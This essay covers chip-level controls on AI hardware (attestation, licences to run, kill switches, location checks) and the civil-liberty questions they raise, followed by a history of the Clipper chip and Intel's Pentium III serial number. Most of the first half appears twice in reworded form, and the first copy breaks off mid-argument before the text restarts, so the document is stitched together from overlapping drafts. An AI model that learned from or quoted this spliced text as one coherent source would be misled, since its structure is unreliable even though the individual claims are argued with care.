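# Hardware controls on AI and civil liberties

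## What chip-level controls can do and which freedoms are at issue

Hardware controls on AI are functions, built into an AI chip or attached to it, that let someone other than the chip's user observe, verify or restrict what the chip does. An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models. Most go into data centres, and the industry also calls them accelerators or data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). Supporters want hardware controls to enforce export rules, check what AI developers report about their work and perhaps eventually police international agreements. Opponents see them as a means of surveillance and remote control inside machines that other people have paid for. They often cite the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen in.

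### Why regulators look to chips

An AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost and send it across a border, but the chips that supply computing power cannot be copied this way. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, based their case for regulating AI through chips on this difference. They estimated that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts, which makes large AI projects hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and officials can count chips and look up how fast they run. Very few firms make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market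 for data-centre GPU design. Those shares date from 2020 to 2023, so they explain how the idea arose better than they describe the market now.

Skilled people are also an input to AI development, but Sastry and colleagues accept that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly restrict what a government may do to track or steer researchers. Chips are appealing partly because officials can count them without watching anyone. But finding a data centre and counting its chips does not show which models run there. The owner would have to monitor the machines and report on them, which Sastry and colleagues concede also raises privacy concerns. Hardware controls are meant to get some of that information from the chip itself, or to make it unnecessary by limiting what the chip can do.

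The safety argument for intervening this early is that waiting may make it too late to prevent harm. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster of chips, but a copy of the finished model runs on far fewer, and a thief or a careless developer can spread copies widely. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, penalties afterwards would undo little of the damage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that monitoring might be appropriate only where the possible harm is so great that no later punishment would suffice. It adds that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule confined to them would leave nearly all computing alone. Such a rule could still affect many people, because a small number of data-centre chips can serve a very large number of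 chatbot users.

### Observing, proving and restricting

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) collects 20 proposals, sorts them into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each one is to working. Several, such as using cloud companies' billing records and inspecting data centres, need no change to any chip. Those that do involve the chip vary widely in how much power they give an outsider.

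| Power | Control | What the outsider gains | Readiness in April 2026, after Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Location check | A rough idea of where the chip is | Near-term in software; strong tamper resistance needs research |
| Observe | Usage meter on the chip | A count of the computation done | Needs research |
| Prove | Attestation | A signed statement about the chip or its software | In commercial use for cloud security; needs research where the owner is hostile |
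| Restrict | Limit on linking chips | A ceiling on the size of a cluster | Speculative at chip level |
| Restrict | Licence to run | A say over whether the chip keeps working | Needs research |
| Restrict | Kill switch | The ability to disable the chip remotely | Needs research; speculative politically |

Observation is the mildest of these powers, and some of the components it needs already exist. A location check estimates how far away a chip is by timing its answer to a signal. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power draw, which engineers use to find faults. Users can reset these counters, though, and a regulator would want to prevent that. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, one of the main aims of chip security has been to protect the user's secrets from attackers, whereas designers of a meter for regulators have to treat the user as a possible attacker.

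Limits on linking chips work because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. A manufacturer could seal a fixed group of chips into a pod with only a slow connection to the outside. Alternatively, each chip could check the identity of its neighbours and exchange data with no more than a set number of them, and a regulator could raise or lower that cap. Ansari is doubtful about all such limits because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections.

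A licence to run is a small digital file. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the issuer signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip stores the matching public key in memory that its owner cannot alter, so a forged licence fails. The file identifies one chip, so an owner cannot share it among several, and includes a number higher than the last one used, so nobody can load it twice. It also sets an amount of work the chip may do. A meter tracks how much is left, and when none remains, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence. In one version that Ansari reports, an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 per cent of its performance.

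Such a licence already works as a kill switch, because the issuer can disable the chip by declining to renew the licence. A different design lets the chip run indefinitely unless someone sends a stop order, so the owner can use it day to day without needing the issuer's continued approval.

The boundaries between observing, proving and restricting are also easy to cross. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes withholding the operating licence from a user who refuses a legally required verification. Under that arrangement, a function that only proves things would become a condition for using the chip.

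### Attestation, step by step

Many designs meant to allow oversight without surveillance depend on attestation, a statement about what a chip is or what it is running, signed with a secret key held in the chip. Companies already use attestation to check computers they rent from others and cannot inspect in person. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the chipmaker AMD's version, explains that without such proof an attacker could run the customer's job unencrypted while claiming otherwise, alter the code before loading it, or substitute another program that imitates the right one.

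Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the Nvidia H100 does it, partly by intercepting the exchanges between the chip and its driver software, because Nvidia publishes few specifications. In outline:

1. **Key.** During manufacture Nvidia burns a secret key, different for every chip, into fuses in the silicon. Only one security processor inside the chip can read it. A certificate from Nvidia vouches for the key.
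2. **Measurement.** The chip records hashes of its firmware (the low-level software that runs it) and of its settings. A hash is a short string that a formula computes from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different string. The finished report has room for 64 of these records.
3. **Signature.** The chip combines its fused secret with some of the firmware measurements to derive a second key, and signs the report with that.
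4. **Check.** A verifier, which here is a program in the customer's own protected part of the machine, follows the certificates back to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia server whether any of them has been revoked. It then tests the signature and compares the hashes with approved values from another Nvidia server. If one of them does not match, the verifier concludes that the chip is not in the expected state. If all is well, the customer can go ahead.

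Nvidia makes the key, vouches for it, can revoke its certificate and supplies the values that count as correct. Much of the firmware is also closed-source. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers in its protected mode, 1,042 fields still returned data, and they called on Nvidia to explain what those fields do and why they need to stay accessible. This is not evidence of a back door, a way into the system that bypasses its normal security and that the owner does not control. But an owner could not rule one out from the public documentation.

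Another limit is that the signature shows only which software the chip loaded. Somebody still has to examine that software to determine whether it is safe or whether its user is obeying the law. Scale was also a limit for some time. Gu and colleagues could protect only one H100 at a time on their test machine, and Ansari still listed the single-GPU restriction in April 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a newer generation in which attestation and encryption cover several linked GPUs, so that prompts, outputs and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) stay protected while in use. A training run across thousands of chips is a far larger job, so the objection about scale probably still applies there to some extent.

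*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* defines the terms engineers use for remote attestation. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. An attester produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. The architecture leaves open who the relying party is. In the cloud it is usually the customer, who is checking up on the host. If a government agency were the relying party, it could use the same steps to check up on the customer.

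### Whose freedom

Whoever possesses a chip can normally control it, if only by unplugging it. The owner is therefore the one who directly loses some control to a kill switch or a licence. Owners include the big cloud companies, AI laboratories and neoclouds, whose main business is renting out AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues note that most AI development runs on rented chips. Customers who rent have no property rights in the chips to defend, but they want to keep their code and data private from the owner, which attestation and encryption help them do. They also want their work to continue, and a stop order aimed at an owner who has broken export rules would halt the customers' work too.

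The controls also affect the person whose data the chip processes, such as a patient whose scan a hospital analyses or someone confiding in a chatbot. This person has usually made no agreement with the chip's owner and may not know who that is. A location check discloses almost nothing about them, but a detailed record of what the chip computed might disclose a lot. Attestation can benefit them, for example when a health service refuses to send their records to a computer that cannot show it is in a sound state.

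Most of the schemes do not currently cover hobbyists with consumer graphics cards. Nvidia's attestation requires data-centre parts and does not work on consumer cards, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), and O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting gaming GPUs from monitoring. It is less clear how long an exemption would last. O'Gara and colleagues warn that cheaper hardware may become able to train dangerous models, which would increase the range of chips that need monitoring. CNAS considers limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs possible if these came under export control. Manufacturers might also have a commercial reason to detect gaming cards wired together for AI training, which some buyers have done against Nvidia's terms of service.

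### Which freedom

People who object to hardware controls on grounds of freedom may have quite different freedoms in mind, and a design that addresses one objection can fail to address another.

Privacy here means a person's ability to keep others from learning what they do, say or possess. Companies make a similar claim for their trade secrets, on commercial grounds. Control over one's property is the ability to decide how to use, alter, lend or sell it. A chip that depends on someone else's key divides that control between the owner and the key holder. Such arrangements already exist. Intel has sold processors with functions that customers must pay to unlock, and CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that similar mechanisms stop iPhone owners from installing unauthorised applications. Freedom to research and publish covers running an experiment without asking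 permission and releasing the results, including a trained model. A licence that applies above a compute threshold (a set amount of computing power) requires researchers to ask permission before they run the experiment.

Freedom from interference is the broadest of the familiar ideas of freedom. Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* gave the best-known modern statement of it, that a person is free to the extent that other people do not obstruct what they could otherwise do. Berlin later added that freedom depends on how many options are open to a person, whether or not they want to take them, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like the cell.

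Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that Berlin's account of freedom is incomplete. In his example, a slave has a kindly master who never gives an unwelcome order. On Berlin's account nothing obstructs the slave, yet the slave can act only because the master allows it. Pettit instead defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that a person is free when nobody has unchecked power to interfere with their choices, whether or not that power is used.

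Suppose a university laboratory buys 500 AI chips with a kill switch. The chips send no data to anyone, but they shut down if they receive a correctly signed order, and a ministry holds the signing key. The laboratory uses the chips for five years and then scraps them, without any order having come. The researchers have lost no privacy. They also seem to have suffered no interference, because they ran every experiment they wanted to run and could have run others. Pettit would say that they still worked at the ministry's discretion for those five years. If no court or rule constrained the ministry's use of the key, they were less free than researchers with ordinary chips, even though the ministry never used it.

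Later defenders of the negative view, notably Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think they can explain this case without a new concept. On their account, a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to them, and with what probability. If the ministry would have used the switch against a laboratory that published embarrassing results, the researchers could not both publish and keep computing, so they had lost some freedom even if they never tried to do both. If there was practically no chance of a stop order under any circumstances, they had lost practically no freedom, which Carter and Kramer think is the right answer. Pettit replied with Berlin's own example of a prisoner. If the prisoner cannot free himself by adapting his wishes to the cell, it is odd to suppose that he can free himself by charming the jailer into leaving the door open. Yet on Carter and Kramer's account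 charm would make him freer, because it lowers the probability of interference.

I doubt that a case about chips can settle this, but the disagreement affects what evidence is relevant. 

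## What chip-level controls can do and which freedoms are at issue

Hardware controls on AI are functions built into or attached to an AI chip that let someone other than the chip's user observe, verify or restrict what the chip does. AI chips, also called accelerators or data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), are processors for training or running large AI models. Most go into data centres. Supporters want to use hardware controls to enforce export rules, check what AI developers report about their work and perhaps one day police international agreements. Opponents see hardware controls as a means of surveillance and remote control inside machines that other people have paid for. They often cite the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen in.

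### Why regulators look to chips

An AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost and send it across a border, but nobody can do that with a chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating AI through chips on this difference. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and officials can count chips and look up how fast they run. Very few firms make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market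 for data-centre GPU design. Those shares date from 2020 to 2023, so they are a better guide to how the idea arose than to the market now.

Skilled people are an input too, but Sastry and colleagues accept that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly restrict what a government may do to track or steer researchers. Part of the appeal of chips is that an official can count them without watching anybody. But a count reveals little about how the chips are used, and finding a data centre does not show which models run inside it. To learn that, officials would need the owner to monitor the machines and report on them, which Sastry and colleagues concede raises privacy concerns of its own. Hardware controls are meant to get some of that information from the chip itself, or to make it unnecessary by limiting what the chip can do.

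The safety argument for intervening this early is that intervening later may be too late. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster of chips, but a copy of the finished model runs on far fewer, and a thief or a careless developer can spread copies widely. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, punishing those responsible would undo little of the harm. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reason similarly in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that monitoring might only be appropriate where the possible harm is so great that no later punishment would suffice. They add that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule confined to them would leave nearly all computing alone. This is a fair reason to expect that few machines would be affected, but a weaker reason to expect that few people would be,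 because a small number of data-centre chips can serve a very large number of chatbot users.

### Observing, proving and restricting

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposals into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each one is to working. Several, such as using cloud companies' billing records and inspecting data centres, need no change to any chip. The proposals that do involve the chip vary widely in how much power they give an outsider.

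| Power | Control | What the outsider gains | Readiness in April 2026, after Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Location check | A rough idea of where the chip is | Near-term in software; strong tamper resistance needs research |
| Observe | Usage meter on the chip | A count of the chip's computation | Needs research |
| Prove | Attestation | A signed statement about the chip or its software | In commercial use for cloud security; needs research where the owner is hostile |
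| Restrict | Limit on linking chips | A ceiling on the size of a cluster | Speculative at chip level |
| Restrict | Licence to run | A say over whether the chip keeps working | Needs research |
| Restrict | Kill switch | The ability to disable the chip remotely | Needs research; speculative politically |

Observation is the mildest of these powers, and some of the tools for it already exist. A location check estimates how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a signal. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power draw, which engineers use to find faults. Users can reset such counters, but a regulator would want a meter that users can't reset. O'Gara and colleagues point out that one of the main aims of chip security has been to protect the user's secrets from attackers, whereas a regulator's meter has to be secure against tampering by the user.

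Limits on linking chips would work because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. A manufacturer could seal a fixed group of chips into a pod with only a slow connection to the outside. Alternatively, each chip could check the identity of its neighbours and exchange data with no more than a set number of them, and a regulator could raise or lower that number. Ansari is doubtful about all of these limits because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections.

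In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence to run is a small digital file that the issuer signs with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, stored in memory that its owner cannot alter, so a forged licence fails. Each licence works on only one chip, so an owner cannot share it among several, and has a number higher than the last one used, so nobody can load it twice. It also sets how much work the chip may do. A meter counts down this allowance, and when it runs out, the chip slows down or stops until a new licence arrives. In one version Ansari reports, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its performance.

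Such a licence already contains a kill switch, because the issuer can disable the chip by declining to renew. A different design leaves the chip running indefinitely unless someone sends a stop order. The owner of a licensed chip depends on the issuer to keep renewing, while an owner under the second design can use the chip without further approval until a stop order arrives.

Chip controls can also shift easily between observing, proving and restricting. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests using operating licences to enforce legally required verification when a user refuses to take part. A function that only proves things would then become a condition for using the chip.

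### Attestation, step by step

Many designs that promise oversight without surveillance depend on attestation, a statement about what a chip is or what it is running, signed with a secret key held in the chip. Attestation is already used commercially, by customers who rent computers they cannot see. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the chipmaker AMD's version, explains that without attestation an attacker could run the customer's job unencrypted while claiming it was encrypted, alter the code before loading it, or substitute a program that imitates the right one.

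Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the Nvidia H100 does it, partly by intercepting the exchanges between the chip and its driver software, because Nvidia publishes few specifications. In outline:

1. During manufacture Nvidia burns a secret key, different for every chip, into fuses in the silicon. Only one security processor inside the chip can read it. A certificate that leads back to Nvidia vouches for the key.
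2. The chip takes measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that runs it) and of its settings. Each measurement is a hash, a short string that a formula computes from a file; changing a single character of the file produces a different string. The report contains 64 of these records.
3. The chip combines its fused secret with some of the firmware measurements to derive a second key, and puts its signature on the report with that.
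4. A verifier, which here is a program in the customer's own protected part of the machine, follows the certificates back to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia server whether any of them is no longer valid. It then tests the signature and compares the hashes with approved values from another Nvidia server. If one of them does not match, the chip fails the check. If all is well, the customer can go ahead.

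Nvidia makes the key, certifies it, can revoke the certificate and supplies the values that count as correct. Much of the firmware is also closed. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers in its protected mode, found that 1,042 fields still returned data, and called on Nvidia to explain what those fields do and why they need to stay accessible. This is not evidence of a back door (a way to bypass the system's normal security that the owner does not control), but an owner could not rule one out from the public documentation.

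The signature also shows only which software the chip loaded. Somebody still has to examine that software to determine whether it is safe and whether its user is obeying the law. For some time, scale was another limit. Gu and colleagues could protect only one H100 at a time on their test machine, and Ansari still listed the single-GPU restriction in April 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a newer generation in which attestation and encryption cover several linked GPUs, so that prompts, outputs and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) stay protected while in use. A training run across thousands of chips is a far larger job, so scale is probably still a limit there to some extent.

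Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define common terms for remote attestation in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. An attester produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. The architecture doesn't specify who the relying party is. In the cloud, it is usually the customer, who uses attestation to check the host. If a government agency is the relying party, the same steps let the state check the customer.

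### Whose freedom

Whoever holds a chip can normally control it, if only by unplugging it. A kill switch or a licence therefore takes some of that control directly from the owner. Owners include the big cloud companies, AI laboratories and neoclouds, whose main business is renting out AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues note, however, that most AI development runs on rented chips. Customers who rent have no property rights in the chip to defend. They want to keep their code and data from the owner, which attestation and encryption help them do, and they want their work to continue. A stop order aimed at an owner who has broken export rules would halt the customers' jobs too.

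Chip-level controls can also affect people whose data the chip processes, such as a patient whose scan a hospital analyses or someone confiding in a chatbot. These people usually have no agreement with the chip's owner and may not know who that is. A location check discloses almost nothing about them, but a detailed record of what the chip computed might disclose a lot. Attestation can also benefit them. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a healthcare system that will not send medical records to a computer unless the computer is known to be in a good state.

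Most of the schemes do not currently cover hobbyists with consumer graphics cards. Nvidia's attestation requires data-centre parts and does not work on consumer cards, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could exempt gaming GPUs from monitoring. It is unclear how long such an exemption would last, since they also warn that cheaper hardware may become able to train dangerous models, which would widen the set of chips that need monitoring. CNAS considers limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs possible if these came under export control. Manufacturers might also have a commercial reason to detect gaming cards wired together for AI training, which some buyers have done against Nvidia's terms of service.

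### Which freedom

People who object to hardware controls on grounds of freedom may have quite different freedoms in mind, so a design that addresses one objection may not address another.

Privacy here means a person's ability to keep others from learning what they do, say or possess. Companies make a similar claim for their trade secrets, on commercial grounds. Control over one's property is the ability to decide how to use, alter, lend or sell it. A chip that depends on someone else's key gives that party part of the owner's control. This arrangement is not new. Intel has sold processors with functions that the customer must pay to unlock, and CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that similar mechanisms keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone. Freedom to research and publish includes running an experiment without asking permission and releasing the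 results, including a trained model. If a licence is required above a compute threshold (an amount of computing power at which a rule takes effect), researchers must ask permission before running any experiment that large.

Freedom from interference is the broadest familiar idea of freedom. Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known modern statement of it in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, where he argued that people are free to the extent that others do not obstruct what they could otherwise do. He later added that freedom depends on how many options people have, whether or not they want them, since otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like the cell.

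Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that Berlin's account of freedom leaves something out. If a slave has a kindly master who never gives an unwelcome order, nothing obstructs the slave on Berlin's account, yet the slave can act only with the master's permission. Pettit instead defines freedom as non-domination, under which a person is unfree if anyone has unchecked power to interfere with their choices, even if that power is never used.

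Suppose a university laboratory buys 500 AI chips with a kill switch. The chips send no information to anyone and shut down only if they receive a correctly signed stop order, for which a ministry holds the key. The laboratory uses the chips for five years, receives no stop order, and scraps them. The researchers have lost no privacy, since no information left the building. They also seem to have faced no interference, because they ran every experiment they wanted to run and nobody blocked others they might have chosen. Pettit would say that they nonetheless worked at the ministry's discretion for five years. If no court or rule constrained its use of the key, he would consider them less free than researchers with ordinary chips, even though the ministry never used it.

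Later defenders of the negative view, chiefly Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think they can explain such cases without a new concept. On their account, a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to them, and with what probability. If the ministry would have used the switch against a laboratory that published embarrassing results, the researchers could not both publish and keep computing, so they had lost some freedom even if they never tried. If there was practically no chance of a stop order under any circumstances, they had lost practically none, which Carter and Kramer consider the right answer. Pettit replied with Berlin's own example of the prisoner. If prisoners cannot free themselves by adapting their wishes to the cell, he argued, it is odd to suppose that they can do so by charming the jailer into leaving the door open. Yet charm does lower the probability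 of interference, so on Carter and Kramer's account it would make the prisoners freer.

The disagreement may never be settled, but it affects what evidence is relevant. Someone who follows Carter and Kramer will ask how likely misuse is, and will give considerable weight to a long record of restraint. The risk of misuse also includes theft. O'Gara and colleagues warn that merely having such power would make an agency a target, and an intruder with the ministry's key might not show the same restraint. Someone who follows Pettit will ask who can stop the holder of the key. O'Gara and colleagues list safeguards that include legal or even constitutional limits, judicial review, public reporting and a rule that several countries must approve any change to the mechanism. Ansari points out that schemes for dividing the power to disable chips among independent jurisdictions exist only as concepts.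 He expects many states to find a single holder unacceptable, which is Pettit's objection applied to governments.

Non-domination can be grounds for supporting hardware controls as well as for opposing them. Pettit gives the state the task of protecting people from private power, and one of the fears behind hardware controls is that AI will concentrate power in very few hands. Public power over chips might reduce domination overall if it is subject to checks, but would add to it otherwise.

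### Four meanings of "optional"

One defence against all these complaints is that nobody has to use the function. How well this answers them depends on whether people can choose a chip without the function, turn it off, keep its output to themselves, or refuse without penalty.

Buyers rarely have a say in what a manufacturer builds into its chips. CNAS recommends building the relevant security features into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips, and notes that once mandated they "need not be used immediately". This is prudent for a government facing an uncertain danger, because new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace what is already in use. But it also leaves the laboratory with the 500 chips subject to a power that could be used against it later, which is the situation Pettit objects to.

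A chip can also have a function that is switched off. The H100's protected mode, for example, is off until someone enables it and the chip resets. But a firmware update could change such a setting. The security module that CNAS outlines would block a chip without up-to-date firmware, to make users install security fixes. That purpose is sound, since unpatched chips are less secure. The same report also proposes using firmware updates to add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. An owner whose chip has a function switched off therefore depends on whoever signs the next update to leave it off.

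Disclosure is a separate matter, since a chip can measure its own use without reporting the result. O'Gara and colleagues say information should ideally leave the chip only with the knowledge and consent of the "hardware owner or operator". That protects the cloud company, but it doesn't extend to the customer who rents from it or the person whose data the customer processes.

Refusal without penalty is the hardest condition to meet, because the purpose of attestation is to let someone treat attested and unattested machines differently. Machines that cannot pass may get "reduced access or privileges", in the words of Birkholz and colleagues, whose examples include a bank that declines to transact with them. One bank is free to make that choice, but if every bank makes it, the owner of an unattested machine cannot use it to bank anywhere, even though no law requires attestation. A regulator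 can produce the same effect by presuming a violation whenever a machine fails to prove compliance. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that officials could assume a chip is in a forbidden country if it responds to a location check too slowly to rule that out.

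## Earlier chips with optional controls, 1993 to 2023

American agencies, legislators and companies proposed optional technical controls for other technologies long before anyone suggested them for AI chips. Five of these proposals, covering telephones, personal computers, televisions and web browsers, became well known. The meaning of "optional" was different in nearly every one.

### The Clipper chip

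In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls to anyone else who had one. Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) designed a substitute chip that let police decrypt the calls. AT&T switched to the new chip and recalled the original model, and in return the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices at over $1,000 each.

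In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), issued on 16 April, the Clinton administration presented the chip, called Clipper, as part of a "voluntary program" to make telephone calls more secure while preserving lawful wiretaps. It relied on key escrow, which means leaving a copy of a secret key with a third party. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a review that Congress had ordered, sets out the procedure:

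1. The factory gives each chip its own permanent key. The government splits a copy of this key in two and stores the halves separately, one at the Commerce Department and one at the Treasury.
2. For each call, the two telephones agree on a temporary key. The chip encrypts the temporary key with its permanent one, adds its serial number, encrypts the whole package again with a key that all Clipper chips share, and sends it along with the call.
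3. Police who are tapping the line already have the shared key. They open the package, read the serial number and take it with a court order to the two departments, which hand over their halves.
4. With the permanent key restored, the police recover the temporary key and can listen to both sides of the call.

Clipper gave strong protection against everyone except the government. Its keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 bits in the standard cipher of the day, and most telephone calls at the time had no encryption. The National Research Council also saw some merit in making police apply to the two departments, since this would leave a record of every tap they decrypted. But it pointed out that escrow deliberately adds a weakness that anyone who obtained the keys could exploit.

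Nobody had to buy a Clipper telephone, and even federal agencies could choose something else. But anyone who used Clipper had to accept escrow, because the standard did not let an escrowed device work with an otherwise identical one without escrow. The National Research Council called this a design choice and noted that people in the debate used "voluntary" in two senses. Some meant that users could decide whether to have escrow, and others meant only that users could decide whether to buy a product with automatic escrow.

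The Council also described how Clipper could stop being optional even if the alternatives stayed legal. An agency could require its contractors to use Clipper. If the chip became popular enough, it could drive other secure telephones off the market. Officials told the Council they hoped it would become the standard in practice.

In 1994 Blaze found a flaw in the scheme. Escrow works only if users can't leave out the package for the police or replace it with a useless one. Blaze tested a related NSA device and found that its check on the package was too weak to prevent this. With modest effort, someone could build a device that sent a worthless package, exchanged encrypted traffic with ordinary escrowed devices, and left the police unable to decrypt it. In a reply that June, the National Institute of Standards and Technology maintained that the design had clearly met its objective and that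 the technology was available on a "strictly voluntary basis" (NIST, 1994). This defence is reasonable if the aim was to catch criminals who would use whatever telephone was at hand, but much weaker if it was to catch those who took precautions.

Some officials had doubted that a voluntary scheme would be enough. On 19 February 1993, two months before the announcement, FBI director William Sessions (1993) sent the National Security Council a briefing paper by a working group from the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department. The group wrote that technical solutions would work only if all encryption products included them, and that this required "legislation mandating the use of Government approved encryption products" or adherence to government criteria. But in May 1994 Jo Ann Harris, a senior Justice Department official, told a Senate subcommittee that the administration had "absolutely no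 intention" of mandating a particular kind of encryption for private use.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained the briefing paper through a freedom of information request. EPIC (1995) argued that Clipper's architects had always known escrow would have to become compulsory, because escrow did nothing for the police while alternatives were legal. The paper shows that agencies behind Clipper wanted a mandate, but not that Harris misstated the administration's policy, since agencies often ask for laws that a president declines to propose. EPIC also exaggerated in calling a voluntary Clipper useless. The National Research Council expected that many criminals would use escrowed telephones out of convenience or carelessness if these were widely available.

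But the administration had not promised to leave other encryption unrestricted indefinitely. When it announced Clipper, it described legal restrictions on stronger encryption as "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. The National Research Council added that no administration can bind the next one, and that widespread voluntary use would create the infrastructure for a mandate. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required police access in encryption products sold within the United States, but it never became law.

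By then Clipper had failed commercially. AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephones by early 1996, and some of those models had no Clipper chip. Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. He blames cost as well as distrust, because Clipper required special hardware while software could increasingly encrypt a call for almost nothing.

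The administration then used export licences to promote a revised form of escrow. From October 1996, companies could export stronger encryption for two years if they committed to building products with "key recovery", the new name for escrow. Licences lasted six months, and companies that made too little progress could lose them. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop the technology. No law required companies to take part, but those that refused could export only weaker products. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules and given up on escrow.

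Craig Jarvis and Keith Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed former officials and opponents to find out why. They conclude that the decisive argument was the technology industry's claim that foreign customers would not buy American products with escrow. Just over a fifth of the 55 people they approached took part, so the conclusion depends on a few people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier, and the participants didn't all agree. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, thought that court rulings against the export rules mattered most. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel when Clipper began, said that nobody had looked very closely at the industry's argument, but that privacy groups were far less formidable without industry on their side. In 2025 Nvidia, which also has foreign sales to protect, cited Clipper as an argument against controls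 in its own chips.

The loss of escrow seems to have barely hindered the police at first. Blaze reported in 2011 that investigators had encountered encryption in only six of the previous year's 3,194 wiretap cases, and that it had not kept them from the evidence in any of the six. However, these figures predate the spread of messaging apps that encrypt by default. They also leave out wiretaps that investigators didn't request because they expected them to fail.

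### Intel's serial number

In January 1999, Intel planned a much simpler function for its Pentium III processor. Each chip would have a unique serial number, which websites could request to help verify a user's identity. Intel said this would make online shopping more secure and deter software piracy. According to the South China Morning Post, the company made about 85 per cent of the world's computer processors, so anyone who disliked the idea had few alternatives.

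Intel offered an off switch instead. In the first version, the number would be on by default and would come back on every time the computer restarted, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*. On 25 January three privacy groups announced a boycott, warning that the chips could be used to track people online. Intel changed its plan the same day, so that the number would stay off unless the user turned it on. In CNNMoney's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999), Jason Catlett of the privacy company Junkbusters welcomed the new default but kept the boycott going until he had seen the technical details.

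The processor serial number was still on in the chip itself, and according to one computer manual, it stayed on until the owner installed a program from Intel that turned it off. In February the German magazine *c't* reported a way for software to switch the number back on. According to IT World Canada, privacy groups feared that a browser could do this without the user noticing, and they asked the US Federal Trade Commission to make Intel recall the chips it had already shipped. Intel said in answers published by The Register (2000) that it had been very open about the function and its uses.

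The serial number also had limited value for shopping. It identified a processor, but people share computers and move between them, so a shop could not rely on it to identify the buyer. In April 2000 an unnamed Intel source told a reporter that the company had left the number out of its next chip. The source said the potential gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us" (quoted in Politech 2000).

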